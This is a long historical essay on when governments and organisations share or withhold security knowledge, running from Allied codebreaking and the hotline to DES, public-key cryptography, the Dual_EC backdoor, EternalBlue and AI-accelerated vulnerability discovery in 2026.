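Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 put two WANO members, the Ukrainian plant operator Energoatom and its Russian counterpart, Rosenergoatom, on opposite sides of a war. Within weeks Russian troops had seized Energoatom's Zaporizhzhia plant, the largest nuclear plant in Europe. Both companies were still members when Engkvist gave his interview late that year. He was in regular contact with both and said they could discuss difficult things without "pointing fingers." WANO had taken no side, and it still had a regional center in Moscow.

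WANO's neutrality kept the Russians and Ukrainians in the same organization, but it did little for Zaporizhzhia, the plant in the most danger. WANO's staff could not travel to Ukraine, so they gave Energoatom most of their help online. They found it practically impossible to get into Zaporizhzhia, and at a meeting in Prague the members asked WANO to do more there. Engkvist supported a protection zone around the plant, but WANO can't negotiate with governments, so he had to leave the negotiations to the IAEA.

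## Secret codes between governments, 1939–1988

A codebreaker who tells a foreign government that its code is weak usually loses a source of intelligence, because the government will replace the code. The warning also reveals how skilled the codebreaker is, so the government may strengthen its other codes. A reactor operator, by contrast, loses nothing by telling a foreign plant about a sticking valve.

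Governments therefore have little reason to warn a rival that its code is weak. The choice is harder with an ally, because an ally's messages contain joint plans and one country's weak code can expose both. A government that has broken its ally's code has to weigh what it learns from the messages against what it would lose if an enemy were reading them too, and it rarely knows whether an enemy is.

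Allies can also tell each other how to read an enemy's code. Neither ally directly loses a source by doing this, but each extra person who knows makes the enemy more likely to find out and change the code.

### Poland's results on Enigma

The German armed forces enciphered their radio messages on the Enigma, a machine whose wired wheels turned as the operator typed, changing the substitution with each letter. Polish mathematicians had been reading these messages since 1933, but the Poles didn't mention this when they met French and British codebreakers in Paris in January 1939. BBC's *Poland's overlooked Enigma codebreakers* describes the meeting as a stalemate in which neither the British nor the Poles would reveal what they knew. The three sides agreed to meet again only if somebody learned something new, according to *Enigma decryption* by Poland's Foreign Intelligence Agency.

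In July the Poles invited the others to a forest outside Warsaw and told them everything. *What's the context* (2019), by a British government historian, attributes the change to the growing German threat. Hitler had taken over Czechoslovakia in March, Britain had promised to help Poland if Germany attacked it, and the Polish general staff wanted closer links with its allies.

The Poles also had less to lose by then. An Enigma used three wheels at a time, and in December 1938 the Germans began choosing them from a set of five instead of three, which raised the number of possible wheel orders from 6 to 60. The Poles worked out the wiring of the new wheels but couldn't afford the equipment to search so many orders every day, while Britain could.

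The Poles gave each ally a copy of the machine and explained their methods, including perforated sheets for finding the day's wheel order. British codebreakers had been stuck, partly because they still relied on linguists while the Poles used mathematicians. The British had not discovered, for example, how the keyboard connected to the first wheel. The Polish mathematician Marian Rejewski had guessed years earlier that the letters ran in alphabetical order. Dilly Knox, the leading British expert, threw a tantrum over how far ahead the Poles were.

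RUSI's *Poland's Decisive Role in Cracking Enigma and Transforming the UK's SIGINT Operations* concludes that Britain broke Enigma because of this meeting. Nobody can know how long the British would have needed alone, but the French experience suggests that written methods weren't enough. *Why the French military cryptanalysis failed to break Enigma* (Foucrier, 2023) reports that French military codebreakers had decided the machine was unbreakable and were completely surprised by the Polish news. The French began to read Enigma only in January 1940, after the Polish mathematicians had fled to France and were working there in person. The British already had more of the necessary skill and could build on what the Poles told them.

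### Churchill's warning to Roosevelt

Britain and the United States approached each other just as cautiously. In August 1940 an American general, George Strong, suggested in London that the two countries exchange intelligence, including their codebreaking results. The American admiral with him said nothing about the Navy's work, and the British promised only to consult, according to the National Security Agency (NSA), the American codebreaking agency. When American codebreakers first visited Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking center, their hosts at first refused to discuss Enigma. The Americans had brought a replica of the machine that protected Japan's most important diplomatic messages, according to an NSA history.

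Both governments found it easier to discuss the enemy's codes than their own, since describing a code to an ally also shows the ally how to attack it. NSA's *Memorandum for Chief of Staff* (1942), an American army paper from July of that year, noted that the two armies had been exchanging codebreaking methods for over a year. Studies and conferences on a similar exchange about their own ciphers had begun only about three months earlier and weren't complete.

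Shortly before that, on February 25, 1942, Winston Churchill had written to Franklin Roosevelt that British experts had worked out some of the tables that American diplomats used. He had ordered the work to stop when the two countries became allies, but he couldn't rule out that their enemies had had some success too. According to the Churchill Archives Centre, he also wanted the two countries' cipher experts to cooperate more closely, and he asked Roosevelt to handle the matter personally and, ideally, to burn the letter.

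Churchill was admitting that Britain had spied on a friendly country, and Roosevelt had no way to check that it had stopped. But Churchill was right about the danger. In 1941 Japan had given Germany copies of American diplomatic codebooks and of the paper alphabet strips that embassies used for secret messages. Germany passed the strips to Finland. Finnish codebreakers then noticed that the State Department reused sets of strips, sending them to another embassy when one had finished with them.

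The State Department made its main improvements in 1943 and 1944, when American codebreakers were finding descriptions of its compromised cipher strips in Japanese messages. It kept using a codebook from 1918 until late 1944, though officially for its least sensitive traffic. Churchill's secrecy may have weakened his warning. His letter was meant to be read by one person and then burned, so it could not tell code clerks which habits to change.

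### The agreements of 1943 and 1946

In June 1943, the US War Department's *Agreement between British Government Code and Cipher School and U.S. War Department* (1943) required Britain and the US Army to notify each other "without delay, giving full particulars" if either learned that an enemy had compromised one of the other's codes. Before acting on the news, they would try to agree on a response that didn't reveal how they had found out. For example, if the Allies learned from an Enigma message that Germany was reading an American code, suddenly changing that code could make the Germans suspect that Enigma had been broken.

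Under the agreement, the two countries would also exchange all their results on the codes of enemy armies and air forces. The United States took main responsibility for Japanese codes and Britain for German and Italian ones. American codebreakers would work on Enigma in Britain, because duplicating the effort would need many more people and put the source at greater risk. The memo recommending the deal to American commanders said it would also give their staff the experience they needed to become independent of the British.

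The two countries extended the partnership into peacetime on March 5, 1946, according to NSA's *UKUSA Agreement Release*. Each promised to give the other the intelligence it got from foreign communications "without request and as a matter of routine" (quoted in Newsday's *Details of Cold War intelligence pact published*). Under a November 1945 draft, since declassified by the NSA, either side could withhold a method when its special interests required, but it had to notify the other and describe the method well enough to show why it mattered.

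When one side promises to share everything, the other side can't see what is missing. That clause addressed this problem. A partner who knows that something is missing can ask for it, offer something in return or plan without it. But the withholding side decided how much to describe, so the clause still depended on trust. By then the partners trusted each other a good deal. The foreword to Benson's *A History of U.S. Communications Intelligence during World War II* (1997) calls their wartime links "perhaps unprecedented in international affairs," at least among voluntary ones.

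### A broken convoy cipher

A shared code can endanger both allies if it has been broken and neither can prove it. In 1941 Britain introduced Naval Cipher No. 3, which the British and American navies came to use for Atlantic convoys. A clerk looked up each word or phrase in a codebook, replaced it with a group of digits and disguised the group with numbers from a table.

The disguise fails when two messages use the same part of the table. Suppose the codebook groups are 3815 and 6240, and the clerk adds 2907 from the table to both without carrying. The results are 5712 and 8147. Subtracting the first from the second, digit by digit without borrowing, gives 3435, which is also the difference between the original groups. The subtraction cancels the number from the table, so a codebreaker with a copy of the codebook can look for pairs of likely words whose groups have that difference. The Germans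 had copies of the codebook, and with three overlapping messages they could usually read parts of the text.

Convoys generated so much traffic that overlaps were common. By December 1942 the Germans were reading 80% of the messages, according to the Naval Historical Society of Australia. British precautions that month stopped them from reading the traffic until February, but after that they sometimes read orders ten or twenty hours before the convoy carried them out.

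On February 18, 1943, German commanders rearranged three groups of U-boats within half an hour, putting them in suspiciously good positions to attack convoy ON 166. Eight days later, American naval codebreakers, who were reading U-boat messages, told their commanders they feared that the Germans were reading Allied messages too. They had no proof, because they didn't have the Allied messages that the Germans might have read.

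The proof that the Germans were reading the Allied cipher came in May, during convoy HX 237's passage. A German message gave the convoy's position on the evening of May 6 as 43°57′N, 48°25′W and its speed as 9.3 knots. After the codebreakers got access to the navy's own files, they found an Allied message for the same time that gave 43°56′N, 48°27′W and 9.5 knots. The positions differed slightly because the Germans used the middle of a square on their map. *Compromise of Naval Ciphers #3 and #5*, a declassified US Navy history, records that the Allies replaced the cipher on June 10.

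The British may have known much earlier. The Independent's *Revealed* reports that Bletchley Park had discovered the break by November 1942. A British list, *Confirmed Cases of Allied Cipher Compromise in 1942*, contains six cases for this cipher, but it was finished in June 1943 and doesn't show when the British recognized each one. In those cases the Germans were 2 to 20 days behind in reading the messages, which would have made the danger look smaller than it later became.

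The chapter on German codebreaking in the same US Navy history, *Compromise of Allied Codes and Ciphers by German Naval Communication Intelligence*, gives several reasons for the delay. The German messages that revealed the compromise were enciphered twice and hard to read. Nobody had a complete file of what the Allies had sent, or in which code. Commanders were reluctant to order an expensive code change without certain proof. The history adds that closer British-American cooperation might have settled the question before May.

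The harm done by the broken cipher is hard to separate from the effects of other German advantages. The Allies lost 120 ships in March 1943, the worst month for the cipher according to The Independent, but U-boats also found convoys by patrolling and by chance. In late May, when the Germans were reading more than ever, they lost at least six U-boats in a failed attack on one convoy. According to the US Navy history, however, the broken cipher undoubtedly increased shipping losses and lengthened the war.

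### The Combined Cipher Machine

The Americans already had the SIGABA and the British had the Typex, both cipher machines with turning wheels, like Enigma but more secure. The US Navy history found no evidence that Germany ever broke either. But neither machine could decrypt the other's messages, and the United States wouldn't give Britain the SIGABA. The SIGABA's main secret was a second set of wheels that made the first set turn irregularly.

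In June 1942 the British and Americans agreed on a compromise. CryptoCellar's *The Combined Cipher Machine (CCM)* credits Don Seiler of the US Navy with attachments for the American SIGABA and the British Typex. Each attachment replaced the machine's usual enciphering wheels with five of its own, so that the two machines enciphered messages identically. British operators could exchange messages with Americans without learning how an ordinary SIGABA moved its wheels.

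Seiler finished the design quickly, but production was slow. The two navies made limited use of the machine from November 1943, and all the British and American services had it by April 1944. In the meantime the navies depended on codebooks, and in October and November 1943 the Germans read messages in the cipher that had replaced No. 3. Sharing the SIGABA itself might have let the navies stop depending on codebooks sooner, but it would still have required building enough machines.

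The compromise machine was also weaker than the SIGABA. German analysts made no progress against it, but according to CryptoCellar the Allies were lucky. After the war the British told the Americans that the machine wouldn't withstand improving methods of attack. In the same discussions, whose record the NSA has released, they described the SIGABA's principles "quite accurately." By then American secrecy was protecting details of a machine whose main idea the British already understood, and it left communications between the two countries less secure.

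Another NSA document shows that American officials still opposed giving any foreign country the complete design, even where technical considerations favored it. A third NSA paper describes a plan they considered for releasing the SIGABA while withholding the principles of a newer version. Their willingness to share an older device once they had a better one resembles the later American policy on nuclear locks.

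### What Britain told Moscow

Britain's exchange with the Soviet Union began after the German invasion of June 1941. British officers taught Soviet codebreakers to read German police ciphers and gave them some other low-grade material, but they never intended to reveal that Britain was reading Enigma. In return, they hoped to receive German messages that only Soviet stations could pick up. The Soviets began to stall in mid-1942, and in November they suggested ending the exchange of radio analysis.

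The following spring, Britain learned from the German interception service's messages that Germany was reading important Soviet ciphers. This also endangered Britain, whose convoys to northern Russia depended on Soviet security. When the two sides met that summer, according to *Sigint Liaison with the Russians* (2022), a historian's account of the exchange, the Soviets mainly wanted to know what evidence Britain had. The British said they had learned of the problem from a disaffected Austrian prisoner and from decoded messages of Japanese military attachés.

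This protected the real source. If the British had told the truth, a Soviet official might have repeated it in a cipher the Germans were reading. But the warning was also easy to doubt, because it was vague and the British were obviously hiding something. The Soviets had particular reason to doubt it, because John Cairncross, a Soviet agent working at Bletchley Park, had been passing them decoded German messages.

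British codebreakers later concluded that Soviet experts had recognized the rest of the British material as low-grade. The Soviets could infer from this that Britain was either withholding its best results or had none worth having. *Sigint Liaison with the Russians* argues that exchanges between codebreakers worked only when each side shared fully, as Poland did in 1939, and that partial exchanges run by outsiders were bound to fail. Better British material might not have changed Soviet behavior, however. The Soviets had also given very little, and during the exchange they seized equipment at a British listening station near Murmansk.

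### The Moscow–Washington hotline

Twenty years later the United States and the Soviet Union needed a private link to each other. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, their leaders had waited hours for messages. In June 1963 they agreed to set up the hotline, a teletype circuit through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio link through Tangier as a backup. Because the circuit crossed other countries, they had to encrypt it, but neither wanted the other to examine its cipher machines.

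They used a one-time tape. A teletype represents each letter by five positions on a paper tape, each either punched (1) or blank (0). The sending machine compares the letter with five random digits from a key tape and sends 1 where the two differ and 0 where they match. If the letter is 10110 and the key is 01101, the machine sends 11011. The receiving machine performs the same operation on 11011 with its copy of the key tape and gets 10110 back.

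An eavesdropper can learn nothing about the letter from 11011, because every possible letter produces 11011 under some key and all keys are equally likely. This holds only if the key is truly random, stays secret and is never reused. If the key were used twice, the eavesdropper could cancel it out, as the Germans did with the tables in the convoy cipher.

The hotline's security depended entirely on the tapes, so the machine didn't have to be secret, and the two governments bought one from a Norwegian company. According to Crypto Museum's *ETCRRM*, the company had developed it around 1953 for Norway's armed forces and NATO, and it stayed on the hotline until 1980. Crypto Museum also reports that the Soviets insisted on making their own keys, so each country made its own tapes and sent them by courier to its embassy in the other capital, which delivered them to the terminal there. A random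 tape contains no clue to how its maker designs other codes, so the two governments had to share almost nothing about cryptography except random numbers.

### Sensors that neither side could forge

Encryption like the hotline's keeps a message secret but doesn't prove that it is genuine. An intruder who knows that 11011 stands for a certain letter can change that letter by flipping one digit, without the key. This mattered for a proposed ban on underground nuclear tests. Each country would place earthquake sensors on the other's territory, and their signals would travel over lines that the host could tamper with. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, scientists could stay with their instruments, but a permanent network would have to run unattended.

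Gustavus Simmons, who managed the applied mathematics department at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, worked on this problem. WordDisk's *Gustavus Simmons* describes his field as protocols that people can rely on even when they can't trust everyone involved. The monitoring country needed to know that the host hadn't replaced the recording of an explosion with one of quiet ground. The host needed to read everything the sensor sent, to check that it wasn't also being used to spy.

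Encrypting the whole signal would stop forgery, but the host couldn't read it. An alternative was to send the measurements unencrypted, followed by a short code calculated from them with a secret key inside the sealed sensor. The host could then read the measurements but couldn't produce the right code for false ones. However, the monitoring country had installed the key, so it could produce valid codes for false measurements. It could invent an explosion and accuse the host, so other governments would have no reason to accept its evidence.

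By the late 1980s, Simmons had reached a solution that used digital signatures, which require one key to sign a record and a different key to check it. Each country puts its own signing unit into the sensor, and a record counts only if it has both signatures. Anyone can have the checking keys and use them to read and verify the record, but neither country can sign for the other. The sensor also has to erase its signing keys if somebody opens it. Even then, the signatures prove only that the record came from the sensor, so the host might still try to fool the instrument itself.

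Simmons also discovered that a signature can carry a hidden message, because some signature methods allow several valid signatures for the same record. In a toy version, a signature is valid if its square, divided by 21, leaves the record as the remainder. For the record 4, the numbers 2, 5, 16 and 19 all work. Whoever built the signing unit can make it choose among the four according to a secret plan, and a host who checks the signature sees only that it is valid. Each choice conveys two binary digits, so five signatures can distinguish 1,024 possibilities, enough to identify one missile silo among a thousand.

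Simmons later said he found such a channel in the 1970s in a scheme for monitoring missiles under the SALT II arms treaty. A reader quoted in ScienceBlogs' *Revisited* (2018) doubts that background, and when Simmons published his history of the discovery in 1996, he could no longer follow some of his old notes. The mathematics holds even if his account is wrong. The NSA accepted that the channel worked in theory but thought it would be easy to prevent in practice. One way to prevent it is to use a method that allows only one valid signature for each record.

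## Public encryption: intelligence agencies and outside researchers since 1970

The digital signatures in Simmons's sensors came from researchers outside government. Until the 1970s intelligence agencies did most of the serious work on codes, in secret. Then banks and other companies began to link their computers and needed codes too. An agency could then find a weakness in a code that its own country's banks relied on. Fixing it would protect the banks, but also every foreign government that used the same code, and might show those governments how the agency broke other codes.

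### The Data Encryption Standard

In the early 1970s a banking customer asked IBM for a way to encrypt the messages between cash machines and a central computer. With help from the NSA, the National Bureau of Standards chose IBM's design as the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977 for unclassified data.

DES encrypts 64 bits of text at a time with a 56-bit key. It splits the text into two halves and mixes them in 16 rounds. In each round it combines one half with part of the key, passes the result through eight lookup tables called S-boxes, and combines their output with the other half. Each S-box turns six bits into four. Without the S-boxes, the cipher could be broken with simple algebra.

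A codebreaker can't follow a single message through the rounds for long, because unknown key bits affect every S-box. Differential cryptanalysis instead follows the difference between two messages. DES adds its key the way the hotline added its tapes, so the key flips the same bits in both messages, and the difference between them as they enter an S-box doesn't depend on the key.

The S-boxes then turn some differences into others more often than chance would. Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, gives an example. When two inputs to the first S-box differ by 110100, 8 of the 32 possible pairs produce outputs that differ by 0010, whereas an even spread would give 2. An attacker can therefore predict 0010 with a one-in-four chance of being right, and chain such predictions through the rounds. If a pair of encrypted messages shows the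 predicted final difference, the earlier predictions were probably right too, and the attacker can work out some of the key.

Don Coppersmith, who helped design DES at IBM, writes that the team knew of differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and chose the S-boxes to resist it. One rule was that no prediction about an S-box could have better than a one-in-four chance of being right. Other rules forced the attacker to make at least 1.6 predictions per round on average. An attack that has to predict 12 rounds therefore needs about 19 correct predictions, which happens at most once in 4¹⁹ tries, or about 275 billion.

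IBM published the whole cipher but not these rules. After talks with the NSA, it kept them secret because publishing them would have revealed an attack that worked against many other ciphers. Coppersmith explains that disclosing the attack would have weakened the American lead in cryptography.

Two Israeli outsiders, Biham and Shamir, found the attack anyway. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (1990), they broke an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer. Their best attack on the full 16-round version was impractical because it needed about 160 trillion messages of the attacker's choice, all encrypted with the secret key.

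So DES users had been protected for over a decade from an attack they had never heard of, and the NSA had kept its advantage over everyone else. But the secrecy left users of other ciphers exposed. The Japanese telephone company NTT designed a cipher called FEAL in the 1980s without knowing IBM's rules, and researchers broke versions of it with differential methods. NTT might have avoided the weakness if IBM had published its rules, but the NSA wanted foreign ciphers to have such weaknesses.

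The secrecy also made a sound design look suspicious. Critics thought the NSA might have built a trapdoor into the S-boxes. Experts at a 1977 workshop judged the cipher sound but complained that they couldn't assess it fully without IBM's design rules, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978). The committee concluded that the NSA had not tampered with the design, but the public had to trust that conclusion until Biham and Shamir's work showed why the S-boxes were designed as they were.

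IBM and the NSA also seem to have missed linear cryptanalysis, an attack that Mitsuru Matsui of Mitsubishi Electric published in 1993. The S-boxes in DES gave little protection against it. It needs fewer messages than differential cryptanalysis, and the attacker doesn't have to choose them. The weakness was more likely an oversight, given the care that went into blocking differential cryptanalysis, though it's possible that the NSA knew of the attack and left DES open to it. A public debate about the S-boxes in the 1970s might have exposed the weakness sooner.

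### The dispute over the 56-bit key

An attacker can always try every key, however good the S-boxes are, and each extra bit of key length doubles the work. The Senate committee found that the NSA had "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient." Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014) reports that, according to an internal NSA history, the agency had wanted to cut the key from 64 bits to 48 and compromised with IBM on 56.

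Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford argued that this key length was too short. In 1977 they published a design for a $20 million machine that would find one key a day, according to Clayton, a Cambridge computer scientist. Nobody outside government built one until 1998, when the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a nonprofit that campaigns for digital rights, spent less than $250,000 on a machine that found a DES key in 56 hours, testing 88 billion keys a second. At that speed, the three key lengths compare as follows.

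| Key length | Who wanted it | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 bits | NSA | 281 trillion | 53 minutes |
| 56 bits | Compromise | 72 quadrillion | 9.5 days |
| 64 bits | IBM | 18 quintillion | 6.6 years |

The NSA had therefore strengthened DES against mathematical shortcuts while leaving it weaker against anyone who could afford to try every key. Bobby Inman, who became the agency's director in 1977, later told Stanford Magazine that the aim was to keep messages private from competitors, but not from a country with "a dedicated effort and capability to break the codes." Outsiders could see that the key was short but did not know the reason for the S-boxes' design, so they knew only how the NSA had weakened DES.

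The NSA couldn't easily reassure outside researchers about DES. In *A History of U.S. Communications Security*, a set of secret lectures for new NSA staff, Boak (1981) wrote that the agency knew of no way to break DES except by trying every key. He wouldn't say whether it could do so, because a "no" would tell foreign governments the upper limit of the NSA's skill and a "yes" would tell them the lower limit.

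### Britain's secret invention

Like every earlier code, DES required both sides to have the same secret key before they could communicate. Armed forces moved huge amounts of key material around the world by courier. James Ellis, of the British codebreaking agency GCHQ, wondered whether the two sides could do without a shared key if the recipient did part of the encryption, and in January 1970 he proved that this was possible in principle.

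Singh explains the idea with padlocks in *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography*. Bob makes hundreds of identical padlocks, leaves them open at post offices and keeps the only key. Anyone can lock a message in a box with one of his padlocks, but only Bob can open the box.

Ellis needed a mathematical operation that anyone could perform but only the recipient could reverse, and his colleague Clifford Cocks found one in November 1973. Bob picks two prime numbers, say 5 and 7, and publishes only their product, 35. To send him the number 2, Alice raises it to the 35th power, divides by 35 and sends the remainder, 18. Bob uses his primes to calculate a private number, 11, for which 11 × 35 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (5 − 1) × (7 − 1). He raises 18 to the 11th power, divides by 35 and gets a remainder of 2, the number Alice sent. An eavesdropper who could split 35 into 5 and 7 could also read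 the message, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to split a product of two primes that are hundreds of digits long.

In January 1974 another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, wrote up a different method. GCHQ kept all of this secret until December 18, 1997, a month after Ellis died. Meanwhile, Diffie and Hellman published the idea in 1976, and in 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT described RSA, a method almost the same as Cocks's.

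Ellis defends the secrecy in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*. He writes that most scientists gain by publishing, but cryptography is most valuable when potential enemies know as little as possible about it. The secrecy kept the idea from other governments for about six years and a working method for about three and a half. That may overstate the gain, because GCHQ itself had trouble using the invention. Hannigan (2016) said in *Front doors and strong locks*, a speech he gave as GCHQ's director, that the computing cost had made early development difficult. The Americans were also unsure how useful the invention was. In lectures written four years after RSA became public, Boak listed the invention's drawbacks and concluded that the NSA was not ready to accept it "as a wave of the future."

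The last twenty years of secrecy achieved even less, because the method was already public. According to Singh, GCHQ was about to reveal its role in 1987, but a retired intelligence officer's memoirs embarrassed the government and made officials cautious again.

The secrecy also did little harm, but only because outsiders made the same discovery. RSA and related methods now protect online payments and private messages. If nobody outside GCHQ had found them, or if an agency had suppressed them, companies would have had no practical way to secure online trade between strangers.

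Hannigan admitted that GCHQ had not been "instinctively keen to share" with academics. The agency later became more open, and even published details of a failed design for a cipher meant to resist quantum computers, so that other cryptographers could learn from it.

### Reviewing papers before publication

The NSA tried to slow outside researchers down. In July 1977 one of its employees, Joseph Meyer, wrote to warn an engineering society that talks at its upcoming cryptography symposium might break arms export law. He gave only his home address, but reporters soon discovered where he worked. The Senate committee found that he had acted on his own. Hellman presented his students' papers for them because Stanford's lawyer thought a professor could better withstand a court case, and the government took no action.

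Hellman had earlier tried to avoid trouble by asking NSA staff which research areas to stay out of. They wouldn't tell him. A list of dangerous topics would have helped researchers cooperate, but it would also have shown everyone which topics to look into.

Other attempts at control also failed. In 1978 the Patent Office ordered George Davida of the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee to keep his encryption device secret or face two years in prison, but withdrew the order after an outcry. Inman had a law drafted that would have restricted sensitive publications, but Congress wasn't interested. He then turned to persuasion. In 1980 the American Council on Education set up a study group of mathematicians, computer scientists, university officials and the NSA's chief lawyer.

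Wallerstein's *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982) describes the group's proposal. Authors would send papers to the NSA when they sent them to a journal. The agency would ask for any changes it wanted and explain them as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, three of them chosen by the president's science adviser, but nobody would have to follow the committee's decision. Davida, the only member to dissent, doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge about real systems and feared that a voluntary system would become compulsory.

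By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers, objected to two, and settled both cases with the authors. *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (National Research Council, 1996) reported that the review system was still in effect, with few requests for changes and no lasting chilling effect on research. Inman, however, recalled that it stopped working after about a decade, as the uses of cryptography multiplied.

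Either way, the review stopped very little. It resembled the committee Breit set up in 1940 to review fission papers, but this time there was no war, and many researchers distrusted the NSA. It also came too late for the most important discoveries. The NSA had even reviewed and approved the application for the grant that funded RSA, because the wording was so general that its staff "did not spot the threat," in the words of the agency's own history. Wallerstein reports that the agency still worried about a "blockbuster" paper slipping through.

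Foreign governments adopted the new methods more slowly than Inman had expected, and American intelligence suffered less damage than he had feared. By 2014 he was more worried about thieves stealing American designs. He told Stanford Magazine that if he could decide again, he would ask how quickly the researchers could make their systems available.

### An open competition and a suspect standard

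By the late 1990s DES needed a replacement, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), formerly the Bureau of Standards, chose one in public. In 1997 it invited designs for an Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) from anywhere in the world. Entrants had to publish and explain their designs. Fifteen designs qualified, and the entrants and other cryptographers spent the next two years attacking them. At the conference where Deutsche Telekom presented its entry, rivals in the audience worked out an attack on it.

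In October 2000 NIST chose Rijndael, a cipher by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, and in November 2001 it became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). Its shortest key has 128 bits. Daemen and Rijmen openly designed it to resist differential cryptanalysis, as IBM had done in secret with DES. This attack predicts how differences between inputs spread through the cipher. They proved that over any four rounds the predicted differences must pass through at least 25 S-boxes, the cipher's substitution steps, each with a probability of at most 1 in 64. Anyone could check the proof. The NSA also examined the finalists, and in 2003 the US government approved AES for its own classified information.

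Openness about a cipher's design was less risky in 1997 than it would have been in 1974. The main attacks were public by then, so explaining how a cipher resisted them revealed no secrets.

A few years later NIST approved a standard that damaged the trust it had earned. Encryption depends on random numbers for its keys, and in 2006 NIST published four ways for computers to generate them. One, Dual_EC, came from the NSA. It uses a secret number s and two public values, P and Q, which are points on a mathematical curve. The generator outputs s × Q, slightly shortened, and uses s × P to make its next secret. Nobody knows how to work back from s × Q to s. But whoever chose the points could know a number d for which P = d × Q. Multiplying the output by d gives d × s × Q, which is s × P. That person could then use one output to predict all the later ones.

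In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed that whoever chose the two points used by Dual_EC, a random number generator in a NIST standard, could have kept a secret number that would let them predict its output. They couldn't tell whether anyone had such a number, and nobody has proved it since. But the NSA had supplied the points without showing how it chose them, and the generator was so slow that there was little honest reason to use it. In September 2013 newspapers reported, citing documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the agency had worked to weaken encryption standards. NIST told people to stop using Dual_EC that month and later removed it from the standard.

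Someone else can also take over a back door. In December 2015 Juniper Networks, which makes network equipment, found unauthorized code in its firewalls. The firewalls used Dual_EC, and somebody had replaced Juniper's Q with another value. Whoever did this could probably read traffic that Juniper's customers thought was private.

The suspicion also spread to NSA help that may have been honest. In 2018 an international standards committee rejected two of the agency's ciphers, Simon and Speck, although nobody had found a back door in either. Several of the opposing delegates came from American allies. In the 1970s the NSA had secretly made DES stronger, and critics wrongly suspected a trapdoor. After Dual_EC, an agency trying to strengthen a cipher this way would find it much harder to get anyone to accept its advice without an explanation.

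### How governments decide whether to disclose a flaw

Most attackers today look for mistakes in the software around a cipher rather than break the cipher itself. If an agency finds a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about, it can report the flaw or keep it secret and use it to break into foreign computers.

The US government has had a formal procedure for this choice, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, since about 2010. It was secret until the White House released a charter in November 2017. The National Security Council oversees it, as Defense Daily's *White House Releases Charter Detailing Software Vulnerability Disclosure Process* reports. An agency that finds a flaw submits it to a board that includes intelligence and law enforcement agencies as well as departments such as Commerce, Treasury and Energy. The board considers how many people use the software, how likely others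 are to find the flaw, how much harm they could do with it and what intelligence it would bring. At least once a year, the board reconsiders each flaw it has kept secret.

This resembles the rule for sharing in the first section, except that different departments argue each side. Outsiders can't check the results. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its review, but it didn't say how serious the other 9% were. In 2023 the government disclosed 39 flaws, including ten it had earlier decided to keep secret, but it didn't say how many it still held. The process also has exceptions, for example when a company sells the government a flaw on condition that it stays secret.

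In 2018 Britain published its procedure for deciding whether to disclose software flaws, and it says that it normally discloses them. Since 2021 China has required companies to report flaws in their products to a government ministry within 48 hours. These reports are often due before a fix exists, so they could give China's intelligence services flaws to exploit.

### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in how Windows computers share files. Former officials told the Washington Post in 2017 that the NSA had used it for more than five years, and one compared using it to "fishing with dynamite." The agency later lost control of the tool.

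- August 2016: A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers announced that it had stolen NSA hacking tools.
- Early 2017: The NSA warned Microsoft about the flaw. Neither has published the exact date.
- March 14, 2017: Microsoft released a fix for the versions of Windows it still supported.
- April 14, 2017: The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue.
- May 12, 2017: WannaCry, a program that used EternalBlue to spread, locked files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and demanded payment. It disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts.
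- June 27, 2017: NotPetya, which also used EternalBlue, caused billions of dollars of damage to companies around the world.

The American and British governments later blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya.

The NSA's warning to Microsoft partly worked, because Microsoft released a fix a month before the leak. But many computer owners still hadn't installed it when WannaCry spread 59 days after its release. An earlier warning would have given them years to install a fix, and newer versions of Windows would have shipped without the flaw. The NSA, however, would have lost what its former staff considered one of its best sources. The agency's calculation depended on the tool staying secret, and the risk of theft grew with every year it kept the tool.

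### What AI changed in 2026

Keeping a flaw secret makes sense only if nobody else finds it. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied more than 200 such flaws in 2017 and estimated that outsiders discover and disclose about 5.7% of a stockpile each year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris estimated that 15 to 20% are rediscovered each year. A flaw's chance of coming out within five years is 25% at a yearly rate of 5.7%, and 56% at a rate of 15%.

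Both estimates date from when people did most of the searching for flaws. The newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Project Glasswing had found 6,202 serious flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects by July 2026. It also reports that in August the security company Mandiant said its AI system had found more than 100 critical flaws in two days during a single investigation. Nobody has yet measured how often such systems find flaws that governments are hiding. But if the rate of rediscovery rose to 50% a year, a flaw would have a 3% chance of staying secret for five years. Rapid7, a security company, wants the government to update the equities process for flaws that AI finds. A yearly review seems too slow if others might rediscover half the stockpile between reviews.

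As flaws are found faster, fixing them also becomes the bottleneck. Many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers, who now receive more reports than they can handle. Reporting a flaw to someone who has no time to fix it may only increase the number of people who know about it.

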